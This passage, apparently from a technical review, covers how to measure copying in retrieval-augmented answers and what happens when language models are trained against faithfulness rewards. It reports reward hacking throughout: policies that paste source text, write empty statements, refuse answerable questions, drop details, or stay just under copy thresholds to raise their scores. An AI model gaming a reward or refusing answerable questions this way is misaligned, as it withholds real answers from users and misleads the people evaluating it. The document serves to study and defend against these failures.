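A second version added an instruction to each training example that either allowed or forbade copying, and reversed the preference when copying was allowed. The team applied it to Tulu3-8B, which had already been through the later stages of training, and mixed in general preference data. With copying allowed, the model could quote almost as well as before (27.5%, down from 28.0%). With copying forbidden, it reproduced 7.6% of web extracts by the same more-than-half measure, down from 19.9%, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction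 following, also fell from 32.8 to 23.9.

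## How to measure copying and decide whether it is a fault

Any figure for copying depends on what counts as a match. The 2019 summarisers copied 71% of their sentences on Reddit posts, where a sentence counted only if it appeared whole in the source. Qwen3.5-9B reached a copy share of 72.8% after training, but that measure counts words inside matches of five or more words. The two figures therefore can't be compared to tell which model copied more.

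### Measures of shared wording

Suppose the assistant tells the resident: "The crossing closed on 3 March after inspectors found corrosion in some cables, and fixing it should take eleven weeks." This sentence has 20 words. A run of nine words, from "closed" to "in", also appears in the council notice, and so do the three words "take eleven weeks". The words "the" and "cables" match only as single words.

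The simplest measure counts new phrases. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and

share of novel n-grams = n-grams in the answer that don't appear in the source ÷ all n-grams in the answer

*SciNews* (2024), a collection of news reports about scientific papers, uses this measure for runs of one to four words. Nine of the 19 two-word runs (2-grams) in the footbridge sentence are new, so its share of novel 2-grams is 47%.

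Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, proposed two measures to compare how 38 publishers write summaries. Their program starts at the first word of a summary and looks for the longest run beginning there that also appears in the article. It marks that run as a fragment and continues from the next word. If nothing matches, it marks the word as new and moves on by one. Then

coverage = sum of the fragment lengths ÷ words in the summary

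density = sum of the squared fragment lengths ÷ words in the summary

The footbridge sentence has fragments of one, nine, one and three words. Its coverage is 14 ÷ 20, or 0.7, and its density is (1 + 81 + 1 + 9) ÷ 20, or 4.6. Squaring the fragment lengths gives long fragments more weight. In the example from Grusky and colleagues, a ten-word summary with fragments of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of 2.5. If each of those seven words were a separate fragment, coverage would still be 0.7, but density would fall to 0.7.

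The two measures are most useful together. The news reports in *SciNews* have an average coverage of 0.74, which looks like heavy copying, but a density of only 0.94. Most of the matches must therefore be single words, as expected when a journalist and a scientist write about the same subject. *PeerSum* (2022), which presents a dataset of peer reviews and editors' summaries of them, warns that density can also mislead, because it depends on the raw length of the fragments and reusing one long technical term can raise it.

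A third approach finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the number of words in the answer gives a percentage. The footbridge sentence shares 11 words in order with the first sentence of the notice ("the", the run of nine and "cables"), so its score is 55%.

Copy share ignores short matches altogether:

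copy share = words inside word-for-word matches of at least m words ÷ all words

Pham and colleagues label sentences using an m of five words and a threshold, τ, of one half. Under this rule, only the nine-word run in the footbridge sentence counts, so the sentence has a copy share of 45% and is labelled authored. If m were three, "take eleven weeks" would also count, the copy share would rise to 60%, and the sentence would be labelled copied.

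| Measure | Footbridge sentence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Novel 2-grams | 47% | Doesn't show whether the old phrases form one long passage |
| Coverage | 70% | Counts common words that match by chance |
| Density | 4.6 | One long name can dominate |
| Longest common subsequence | 55% | Misses text in a new order |
| Copy share, m = 5 | 45% | Misses runs of up to four words |
| Copy share, m = 3 | 60% | Counts ordinary names as copying |

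### Choosing the minimum match and the threshold

If the minimum match is low, a writer can be penalised for using the right name. "The Mill Lane footbridge is closed" has six words, and the first four match the notice. At m = 3, its copy share is 67%, so it counts as copied, even though there is no other way to name the bridge. At m = 5, the four-word match is too short to count, so the copy share is zero.

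A high minimum misses short copied sentences. At m = 5, a four-word sentence can never count as copied. The sentences that Llama-3.1-8B wrote most often after training on the faithfulness reward were "A film was made" and "A song was released", and the test would label both authored even if they appeared in the passages.

How the text is prepared also matters. Pham and colleagues lowercase everything and remove list markers, headings and emphasis before they look for matches. They also report copying by word and by sentence, since an answer with a 50% copy share may consist of half-copied sentences or combine fully copied sentences with new ones.

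No setting of m and τ is correct for every task, so a developer should choose them before training and repeat the final count at a second setting to see whether the conclusion changes. This is especially important if the copy test is part of the reward, because the policy can then learn to write sentences that are 49% copied to stay under a 50% threshold. Pham and colleagues check for this by counting sentences with copy shares between 0.40 and 0.50 and by recounting with the threshold at 0.4.

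The same program can also detect copying from the prompt, with the resident's question in place of the notice as the source.

### Close paraphrase

Every measure of shared wording can miss text that follows its source closely in slightly different words. For example, a version of the notice might read, "The Mill Lane footbridge shut on 3 March after engineers found corrosion in some of its main cables." Only three of its 18 words are new, but they break the copied text into runs of at most four words, so the copy share at m = 5 is zero.

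The longest common subsequence detects this trick because 15 of the 18 words (83%) still appear in the original order. Pham and colleagues use it to search for near-copies, which they define as authored sentences that score at least 0.8 against the closest sentence in the passages. For comparison, the median authored sentence from their untrained models shares about 42% of its words, in order, with its closest source sentence.

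More thorough rewording defeats this check too. "Corrosion in two main cables, which inspectors discovered, is why the footbridge shut on 3 March" scores only 31%, although it adds nothing to the notice. A measure based on meaning would detect the resemblance, but it would also flag every accurate summary, since a good summary has to mean the same as part of its source.

At this point it is more useful to ask what the writer did with the source to produce a sentence. *FEQA* sorts summary sentences by how the writer formed them, from lightly editing one source sentence to condensing several. "You should be able to cross again from about 19 May" combines two sentences of the notice and adds eleven weeks to a date. The paraphrase about corrosion does neither. A person can usually tell these two kinds of sentence apart, and may also recognise a borrowed idea. Automated plagiarism detectors missed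 borrowed ideas in Gupta and Pruthi's study of machine-written research proposals.

### Searching the training text

To measure copying from memory, a developer needs to compare each answer with the training text. That text may run to trillions of words, so checking it one document at a time would take far too long.

An index called a suffix array makes the search practical. A program lists every position in the training text and sorts the list alphabetically by the text that starts there, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. A search can discard half of the remaining list at each step, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. The developer looks up every run of words in an answer and calculates the copy share from the matches, as with a supplied document.

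The minimum match has to be longer when the source is a large collection of text than when it is a single notice, because a run such as "at the end of the" appears in almost any large collection. Chen and colleagues counted 11-word runs when they measured how much models recite in stories, poems and speeches.

Even a long match may not be a fault. The policy may have copied the words from its prompt, so the program should first exclude any match that also appears in the prompt. Some famous lines appear in thousands of documents, and a policy may quote one because the user asked for it. The developer also needs to run the starting model on the same prompts. If both models recite at the same rate, even a high one, the reinforcement learning didn't cause the recitation.

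Many developers start from a model whose maker hasn't published the training text. They can search a large public collection instead. A long match there is still evidence of copying, but finding none is only weak evidence against it, since the source may be missing from the collection. A policy that changes one word in every ten would also escape a search for exact runs of 11 words.

### What to track besides copying

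A falling copy share may only mean that the policy has learned another way to raise its reward, as Llama did when it began producing empty statements. Pham and colleagues therefore track several measures and compare each with its value for the starting model.

| Measure | Definition | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Copy share | Words inside matches of five or more ÷ all words | Rises by more than 3 percentage points |
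| Length | Words per answer | Falls below 85% of the starting model's |
| Vacuous share | Supported authored sentences that the question alone supports ÷ all supported authored sentences | Rises by more than 3 points |
| Refusal rate | Answers in which every sentence declines to answer ÷ all answers | Rises by more than 3 points |
| Authored error rate | Unsupported authored sentences ÷ all authored sentences | Doesn't fall |
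| Supported authored sentences | Average number per answer | Falls |

The limits of 3 points and 85% are judgement calls. When the team raised the margin from 1 to 10 points, the number of flagged results from three comparison methods fell from 59 to 29 out of 60. A developer with a small evaluation set needs a margin wide enough to exclude chance differences.

An evaluation should report the authored error rate with the count of supported authored sentences, because a policy can lower the rate by writing less. Suppose a policy writes four sentences of its own per answer and one is unsupported, an error rate of 25%. If it stops writing the two hardest, including the unsupported one, the error rate falls to zero. But the policy is no better at writing any of the four, and readers now get two supported sentences instead of three.

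A policy should refuse when the passages lack the answer, so a rise in refusals isn't always bad. Pham and colleagues had a judge check 575 refusals by the untrained models, and it found that in 85.4% of cases the passages didn't answer the question. If refusals rise, the developer needs to check the new ones the same way.

The judge that supplies the reward shouldn't be the only judge used to measure the result, because training may have exploited its mistakes. Pham and colleagues measured the authored error rate with Gemma-4-31B, which is from a different model family than the reward's checker. They set its cut-off using half of the human-labelled answers in RAGTruth and tested it on the other half. Gemma's balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the reward's checker.

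Different evaluators can give very different error rates for the same text. Before training, the error rate for Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences on ASQA was 5% according to Gemma, 10% according to the checker AlignScore and 18% according to another checker, MiniCheck-Flan-T5. A single rate is therefore a poor measure of how often a model is wrong. A change in the rate is more informative if all the evaluators agree on its direction.

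Agreement between separate checkers still isn't proof, because they may all favour wording close to the source. People need to read some of the output without knowing which model wrote it. For each of 250 questions, Pham and colleagues drew one authored sentence at random from each of two models, and two graduate-level annotators judged whether the passages supported each sentence. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about eight percentage points. On 150 sentences that both annotators read, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

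Checking individual sentences doesn't show whether the whole answer was useful, so the annotators also compared pairs of complete answers. The experience with the 2019 labellers is a reason to tell annotators explicitly how to treat copied text in such comparisons. Pham and colleagues gave their annotators and their language-model judges the same neutral instructions on quoting.

### Testing the judge with paraphrases

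These measures describe the policy. A developer can test whether a judge rewards copied wording in itself by changing the wording and keeping the content the same.

1. Collect copied sentences that the judge accepts or scores highly.
2. Reword each one, and have a person or another model confirm that the meaning is the same.
3. Score both versions in the same context, and average the difference.
4. Do the same with sentences that the policy wrote itself.

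The fourth step is to reword sentences the model wrote itself, as a control. Rewording can make any text clumsier, so a lower score for a reworded copy doesn't prove that the judge rewards copying. If rewording lowers the score by 0.08 on average for copied sentences and by 0.02 for the model's own, about 0.06 of the drop comes from moving away from the source.

The result helps separate the two causes of the support gap. Suppose a checker accepts 98% of copied sentences, 96% of accurate paraphrases of them and 88% of the sentences the policy writes itself. Two points of the ten-point gap then come from wording and eight from differences in what the sentences claim, so a checker that accepted accurate paraphrases as often as copies would still reward copying.

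The closest published version of this test is the comparison of 404 pairs by Pham and colleagues. They used it to choose among three sets of instructions for judging whole answers, and kept Mistral-Small as a second judge despite its preference for copied wording. They didn't apply the test to the support checker that supplied the reward. The test also compared whole answers, so it shows which version a judge prefers but not how much reward a policy would gain.

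Two other tests in the same study cover problems that a paraphrase test would miss. In 200 pairs, one answer had an extra sentence that only repeated a point, and Gemma preferred the padded answer in 15.5% of them. In 153 pairs, the team replaced a supported sentence in one answer with an unsupported one, and Gemma preferred the intact answer in 99.3% of them. The second test is essential because a judge that chose at random would pass the paraphrase test perfectly.

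All three tests used answers from untrained models, and the team fixed its rule for choosing the instructions before looking at any trained policy. A developer who adjusts a judge after seeing the results can easily end up with one that favours the method they prefer.

### Comparing models at the same level of copying

If a trained policy is more accurate than its starting model and also copies more, the developer needs to know how much of the gain copying alone would have produced. Ladhak and colleagues call the remainder effective faithfulness, which is a system's faithfulness score minus the score expected at the same coverage. They estimate the expected score from a line through the results of their four control models.

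This comparison can reverse a ranking. The team also built a selector, which takes one headline from each of the four control models and picks the most reworded one that a checker accepts. The checker is a version of FactCC that they retrained on human ratings. The control figures in the table are again straight-line estimates for Gigaword.

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at that coverage | Effective faithfulness |
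|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 points |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 points |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 points |

Loss Truncation scores three points higher than the selector on raw faithfulness, but about three points lower at equal coverage, because the selector stays accurate while rewording much more. With only 200 articles, the selector's gain of 2.5 points over the control could be luck. That is less likely because the selector also beat the controls on WikiHow, a set of how-to articles.

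A developer who trains a policy by reinforcement learning can build a similar line with less effort, for example by asking the starting model to quote more in some answers and less in others, then plotting accuracy against copy share. The questions should be the same at every level of copying, because models may copy more on easy ones. People or a held-out checker should judge accuracy. If the trained policy copies more than the starting model does under any instruction, the developer has no control to compare it with and can only guess its expected accuracy by extending the line.

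### The case against copying

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested four commercial search engines that write answers with citations. They put 1,450 questions to each engine in early 2023, and 34 annotators rated the answers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. For each supported statement, annotators also marked the sentences on the cited page that supported it, and the team used BLEU to measure how much the statement overlapped with those sentences.

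| Search engine | Citation precision | Similarity to the cited text (BLEU) | Perceived usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 28.6 | 4.62 |

Engines with more precise citations seemed less useful (correlation −0.96), and precision rose with similarity to the cited text (correlation 0.80). Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both results, because copied text nearly always matches its source but may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat instead copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately.

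Four engines are too few to establish a link between copying and citation precision. The positive correlation depends on Bing Chat alone and becomes negative without it. Among the other three engines, perplexity.ai's text was the least similar to its sources, but its citations were the most precise. The engines also differed in many ways besides how much they copied.

Annotators rated "perceived usefulness" before they checked the citations, so an answer could earn a high rating for unsupported claims. YouChat had the highest rating, although its citations fully supported only 11.1% of its statements. The ratings differed by less than 0.3 points. The study gives good reason to check whether copied text answers the question, but it doesn't show that readers are better off with less copying.

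### The case for copying

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, deliberately train models to copy so that they rely on the documents they receive rather than on memory. A doctor who asks about a rare disease may not know enough to notice when a model favors its memory over the documents, and quoted text is easier to check than a paraphrase. The researchers also found that, in RAGTruth's answers to 839 questions, models that copied more made fewer unsupported claims.

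One study compared ways of prompting a model to copy. In the strictest, the model only selects and reorders sentences from the source. In another, it repeatedly revises its answer in response to feedback on copying, accuracy, relevance and fluency. With Mistral-7B, an earlier prompting method had an average score of 77.6 from two support checkers and a perplexity of 26.8. Strict copying raised the support score to 87.7, but it also raised perplexity, which is higher for less natural text, to 47.3. Repeated revision had a support score of 87.3 and a perplexity of 21.0. The support checkers may be biased towards copied wording.

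The team then used the answers to train models by direct preference optimization, starting from only 365 questions with passages. The main test was FaithEval, where a model gets credit for following passages that contain deliberately false statements. Three models reached accuracies between 89.3% and 92.8%, 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points above the best rival method. Average accuracy with ordinary, truthful passages also rose, from 90.3% to 95.7%.

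The FaithEval gain overstates the benefit of copying. Of the 365 training examples, 241 came from FaithEval. The team removed them from the test, but none of the rival methods had trained on that dataset. The largest gain, 24.5 points, was over two methods that involve no training. The strongest rival had trained on ConFiQA, and it did better on all three parts of that test with Llama-3-8B and on two of the three with Mistral-7B.

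Where a correct answer was available, Long and colleagues also added it to the best copied response and added wrong answers to the others. The models could therefore have improved by learning which conclusions to draw from a passage, as well as by learning to copy. The results show that training on heavily copied answers can make a model follow its sources much more closely, but they don't isolate the effect of the copying.

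Following the source helps only if the source is correct. If the council notice misprinted the closing date, a high score on a test like FaithEval would mean the assistant repeated the misprint. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reproduce biased or incorrect material.

### Which tasks call for copying

Copying suits tasks in which the exact words matter, such as reporting the terms of a contract, the dose on a label or what a person said. It also suits questions that one passage answers directly. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, citation precision was highest (81.5%) for questions that have a short answer and are answered by a paragraph of Wikipedia, and lowest (67.8%) for essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Copying can also be the safer choice for a model that paraphrases badly, as GPT-2 did in 2019.

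Copying works badly when the sources don't state the answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of asking how many Grammy awards Beyoncé has won without the group Destiny's Child. The sources may list her total and the group's awards but not the difference, and the engines often answered such questions with a stilted collection of related facts. The resident who asks when the footbridge will reopen has the same problem, because the notice gives only a date and a number of weeks. Explanations for beginners, comparisons between sources that disagree, and original writing also require something the sources don't contain.

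One assistant may receive all these requests, so a single target for copy share makes little sense. A developer can instead group the evaluation questions by type of request and examine each group separately. A higher copy share on requests for exact wording may be an improvement. On questions that require arithmetic or explanation, the developer should check whether the answers still contain what the reader needs. Pham and colleagues do this by having a judge split a reference answer into key points and count how many the policy's answer conveys. If copying and the reward rise while that count falls, the copying is a fault, even if every copied sentence is true.

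## Penalties on the policy, and where they move the problem

A developer who decides that the policy copies too much can restrain it without changing the judge. Most would start with a KL penalty, since GRPO's usual settings already include one. If that isn't enough, they can penalize copied words in the reward, or replace reinforcement learning with training on ranked pairs of answers. In the one study that compares all three, each led to less copying than training on the faithfulness reward alone. But the policy either raised its reward by other means or still copied more than it had before training.

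### The KL penalty as a brake

A KL penalty should help if the judge is reliable near the starting model and less reliable further away. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes with that distance. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then trained policies against the smaller models. They could then check the large model's "gold" score at any point in training.

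The gold score rose at first and later fell, although training was still raising the small model's score. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the small reward model. The formula puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). It has the gold score back at its starting level once the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. More training comparisons for the reward model gave better gold scores, but as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, the team found no explicit rule for how much the extra data helps.

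Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. At any given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the small reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

A KL penalty is most useful against exploits that are far from the starting model, and copying can be very close to it. Suppose a model pastes text in 10% of its answers. Raising that to 57%, as in the earlier forecast, requires a KL divergence of only about 0.67 if nothing else changes. For comparison, picking the best of four sampled answers produces a divergence of 0.64 by the formula that Gao and colleagues use. Pasting text in every answer would require 2.3, and their best-of-n tests went up to about 10.

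The penalty's coefficient, β, also doesn't reliably predict how far a policy will move. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes moved quite different distances, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold a target distance. A developer comparing two penalties should therefore report how far each policy moved. Some recent training recipes omit the penalty altogether, including the one for factual answers in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

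### Judges with extreme errors

A KL penalty can fail even when the policy barely changes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the judge's score as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the error gives the scores a heavy tail while true quality has a light tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, yet are no better than it. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

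Suppose a judge gives the starting model's answers more than x points with probability 1/x³. One answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.15. Scores above a million are far rarer, but a policy that reaches them once in 100,000 answers also gains at least 10 points on average, and its divergence is only about 0.0003. Nearly all of its answers are the same as before, so their true quality hardly changes.

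Pham and colleagues cite this theorem when they discuss the limits of KL penalties, but it can't explain their results. A faithfulness reward always lies between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. The theorem is more relevant to reward models whose scores have no fixed limit, but the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. The researchers also searched for token strings with extreme scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.026 points, at a KL divergence of 13.

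If the judge's error has light tails and is independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens. Copying breaks the independence condition, because the judge overrates a particular kind of answer. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its errors on middling answers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for higher and higher scores then leads to answers of average quality, because an extreme score is more likely to come from a middling answer with a large error in its favor than from an excellent answer. A model may be able to exploit pasted answers in a similar way, since they are usually accurate but often not very helpful.

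### What the KL penalty did to a faithfulness reward

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with each of the three defences. The table shows the results on ASQA as percentages, except for the word counts.

| Training | Copy share | Refusals | Vacuous share | Words | Exact match | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 73.5 | 45.5 | 87.1 |
| KL penalty | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 60.0 | 41.8 | 92.3 |
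| KL and copy penalties | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 36.9 | 20.2 | 92.0 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 | 55.7 | 41.8 | 94.6 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 59.7 | 43.8 | 90.4 |

This comparison comes from a single preprint, and the team trained each defence only once per model. The significance tests account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs, so small differences between rows may not recur. The team also proposed its own method, which credits only sentences the model writes itself, and didn't tune the penalties it compared with that method.

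With β at 0.04, the KL penalty held copying near its starting level, and exact match stayed much higher than it had without a penalty. But answers became about a fifth shorter and somewhat less informative, and refusals more than doubled.

The rise in refusals was partly appropriate, because the prompt told every model to say when the passages didn't contain the answer. Across all the models and question sets, a judge found that the passages didn't answer the question in 79.0% of refusals under the KL penalty, compared with 85.4% for the starting models. So the extra refusals were somewhat less accurate but mostly defensible.

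The penalty didn't keep copying down on every model. Llama-3.2-3B's copy share on ASQA rose from 49.3% to 57.9%, while its refusals fell. Qwen3.5-4B copied less than before, but it refused 27.7% of ASQA questions, up from 5.7%, and 75.7% of ELI5 questions. A developer who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

Pham and colleagues argue that no other value of β would have helped, because under the formula for the best policy, a larger β shrinks the gain in reward and the shortcut together. The argument is sound for the best policy, but they didn't test other values. A developer might also accept a smaller gain in exchange for a smaller shortcut.

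### Charging for copied words

The direct remedy is to train on R − λc, where R is the faithfulness reward, c is the answer's copy share and λ sets the price of copying. Pham and colleagues set λ to the support gap, s_c − s_a. With ρ again standing for the share of copied sentences, charging λ for each unit of ρ turns the earlier formula for the reward into

R − λρ = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a − λ)

When λ equals s_c − s_a, the bracket is zero and the score no longer depends on how much the policy copies. With a smaller λ, copying would still raise the score, and a larger λ would penalize even harmless quotation. The cancellation is only approximate because the actual penalty counts copied words, while the formula counts copied sentences. For Qwen3.5-9B, λ was 0.071.

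If this had worked as intended, the policy would have had no incentive to copy more or less, and its copy share would have stayed near the 39% that the KL penalty alone produced. Instead, it fell to 11.8%. By the end of training, the policy refused nearly two thirds of the questions, and its text contained less than half as many of the expected short answers as before training.

GRPO's scaling probably explains part of the fall in copying. Suppose the checker accepts every sentence in four answers whose copy shares are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Without the penalty, all four score 1, so they provide no training signal. With it, their scores run from 0.943 to 0.986. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns those small differences into advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. A λ ten times smaller would give nearly the same advantages, so in groups like this, choosing a small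 λ does little to weaken the push against copying.

The calculation behind λ also assumes that a policy that stops copying will write average sentences of its own. The policy can instead learn to write the safest sentences, which say almost nothing. When asked what Linux is and why it is popular, the trained policy answered, "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question," although the passages called Linux an operating system and explained its popularity for web hosting. The refusal contains no copied text, so the penalty does not reduce its reward.

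The checker must have accepted most of these refusals. The average faithfulness reward was 92.0%, so even if every other answer had scored 1, the refusals would still have averaged about 0.88. Many of them probably count as vacuous too, which would explain why the refusal rate and the vacuous share rose together. Across all the models and question sets, 47.2% of the refusals under the copy penalty were on questions the passages at least partly answered.

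The Llama models responded differently. On ASQA, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals rose only from 6.9% to 10.4%, but its answers shrank from 24 words to 14.

### Training on pairs matched for copying

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the judge only to prepare the data. Pham and colleagues sampled answers from the starting model, ranked them by the faithfulness reward, and trained the policy to make the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. Answers that copy more tend to score higher, so the preferred answers contained more copying, and training on them raised the policy's copy share to 53.4%.

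Matching removes that difference from the data. In the matched pairs, copy shares differed by at most 0.02 and sentence counts by at most one. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) similarly chooses pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%, so that the policy can't learn simply to write longer or shorter answers.

With matched pairs, refusals and the vacuous share didn't change, and exact match fell by less than two points. This was the mildest side effect of any defence in the comparison, though the reward also rose the least. Still, the copy share went up to 44.9%, and the proportion of answers with no authored sentence rose from 15.4% to 24.7%.

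Pham and colleagues conclude that preferring better-supported answers is enough to bring a policy's answers closer to the passages. This is probably because matching equalises only copied runs of five or more words. Among sentences that don't count as copied, the checker still most often accepts those closest to the source. The preferred answer in a matched pair may therefore be the closer paraphrase, and a policy that learns to stay closer to the source will sometimes reproduce it exactly. A developer could test this by also matching the pairs on paraphrase similarity.

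DPO can also over-optimize an imperfect score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting the training objective for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance but didn't stop quality from declining, and may have made the decline worse.

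### Why closing one route opens another

A faithfulness reward gives credit for any sentence that the checker can't reject. The table lists some possible answers to the resident who asks why the footbridge is closed and when it will reopen. It assumes that the checker accepts the refusal, as it seems to have done in most cases above, and uses a λ of 0.071.

| Answer | Faithfulness reward | With the copy penalty |
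|---|---|---|
| Gives the cause and the May date in new words, and the checker accepts both sentences | 1 | 1 |
| The same answer, but the checker can't follow the arithmetic and rejects the date | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pastes the whole council notice | 1 | 0.93 |
| "The bridge is closed at the moment." | 1 | 1 |
| "The notice does not answer the question." | 1 | 1 |

The penalty slightly reduces the reward for copying, but it doesn't make a useful answer any less risky to attempt. An empty sentence or a refusal gets just as much reward with less risk, so the policy learns to produce those instead.

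A KL penalty can block these routes only by subtracting a lot of reward, and at first it subtracts little. The starting model already refused 6.1% of ASQA questions, and raising that to 14.7% takes a KL divergence of only about 0.05. At β = 0.04, the resulting penalty is 0.002 of reward. Refusing 64.5% of the time raises the penalty to about 0.05, less than the checker deducts for one rejected sentence in a ten-sentence answer. These figures are minimums, because they count only the change in how often the policy refuses, but GRPO's scaling weakens the penalty further relative to the reward.

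The developer could add a penalty for refusing, but some refusals are correct, and punishing them would push the policy to answer even when the passages don't contain the answer. Research on factuality rewards has shown that a bonus for longer or more detailed answers has its own weakness. Factuality rewards check an answer's claims against outside evidence instead of supplied passages, so we can learn little about copying from them, but the policy has a similar choice of shortcuts.

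*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that includes terms for detail and relevance to avoid overly short answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tested what such terms do. Rewarding only the share of correct claims raised that share by 24.7 percentage points. The answers also became more detailed, but they won only 43.5% of comparisons with the starting model's answers, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant. Adding a relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%, with nearly the same gain in accuracy. When the team gave the detail term much more weight, the policy made 88% more factual claims than the starting model, and the win rate dropped to 45.7%.

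An extra term in the reward can work if it measures something readers want and has enough weight. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran several published methods and found that one method's reward included relevance but gave it so little weight that adding true claims unrelated to the prompt still raised the reward. Another method's reward favoured brevity.

### A case where the penalty mostly worked

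Training against a support judge doesn't always lead to heavy copying. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. An entailment model supplied the reward, and a KL penalty kept the policy near a summariser trained on example summaries. The last column gives the share of summaries that human raters found fully supported.

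| Model | Entailed, by the judge | Coverage | Density | Words | Supported, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 68.9% | 0.79 | 21.7 | 27.3% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 83.2% | 72.1% | 0.91 | 20.1 | 39.0% |
| Weaker KL penalty | 94.7% | 75.0% | 0.98 | 17.7 | 56.6% |

The summaries used more of the article's words, but the low density shows that they rarely contained long copied passages. People also found them better at picking out what mattered: 78.0% passed that test under the weaker penalty, up from 61.6%. (The two trained versions also differed in how randomly they chose words during training, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference between them.)

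Copying may have stayed rare because this summariser had learned from highly reworded summaries and already seldom copied long passages, so further training had little copying to amplify. It also wrote only one sentence per summary, so it couldn't raise its score by deleting others.

The policy could still leave out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries that the judge had reclassified during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as a place or a time. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something vaguer, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. A much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, left out so much that its summaries shrank to half the length of the reference summaries, even under the stronger KL penalty.

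Human raters were also far stricter than the judge. Under the weaker penalty, the judge accepted 94.7% of the summaries, while people accepted 56.6%. Most of the errors people found were names, numbers, places or job titles that weren't in the article. The entailment model had accepted most of these summaries, so the reward did not train the policy to correct the errors.

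## Rewarding only the sentences a model writes itself

A copy penalty is subtracted from the faithfulness reward, which itself stays the same. Pham and colleagues propose changing what is rewarded. Their method, authored-sentence credit (ASC), gives a sentence credit only if the policy wrote it in its own words, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. ASC also gives each sentence its own advantage. Scoring sentences separately is an older idea and doesn't stop copying on its own.

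### Scoring each sentence for support

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a model to answer questions from supplied passages using three judges. One scored each part of a sentence for relevance, another scored each sentence for factual accuracy, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness. They attached each score to the last token of the text it covered, so that PPO could credit the score to that text. People found fewer factual errors in this model's answers than in those of a model trained on a single preference score.

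When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance judge, answers became 76% longer and the policy copied a lot of text from the passages. Relevance scoring seems to have limited copying, presumably because much of the copied text was off topic. The accuracy judge did less to discourage copying. The team examined 20 of its mistakes and found that they often involved heavily reworded sentences, so the policy could avoid these misjudgments by copying.

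Huang, Hu and colleagues applied the approach to answers with citations in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024). A sentence gained 0.2 if the passages it cited supported it and lost 0.2 if they didn't. After the model was fine-tuned on its own best samples and then trained with reinforcement learning, its citations supported 60.9% of its sentences on ELI5, compared with 55.6% when the same rewards were combined into one score per answer. They also noticed that answers became more extractive after training, but didn't measure by how much.

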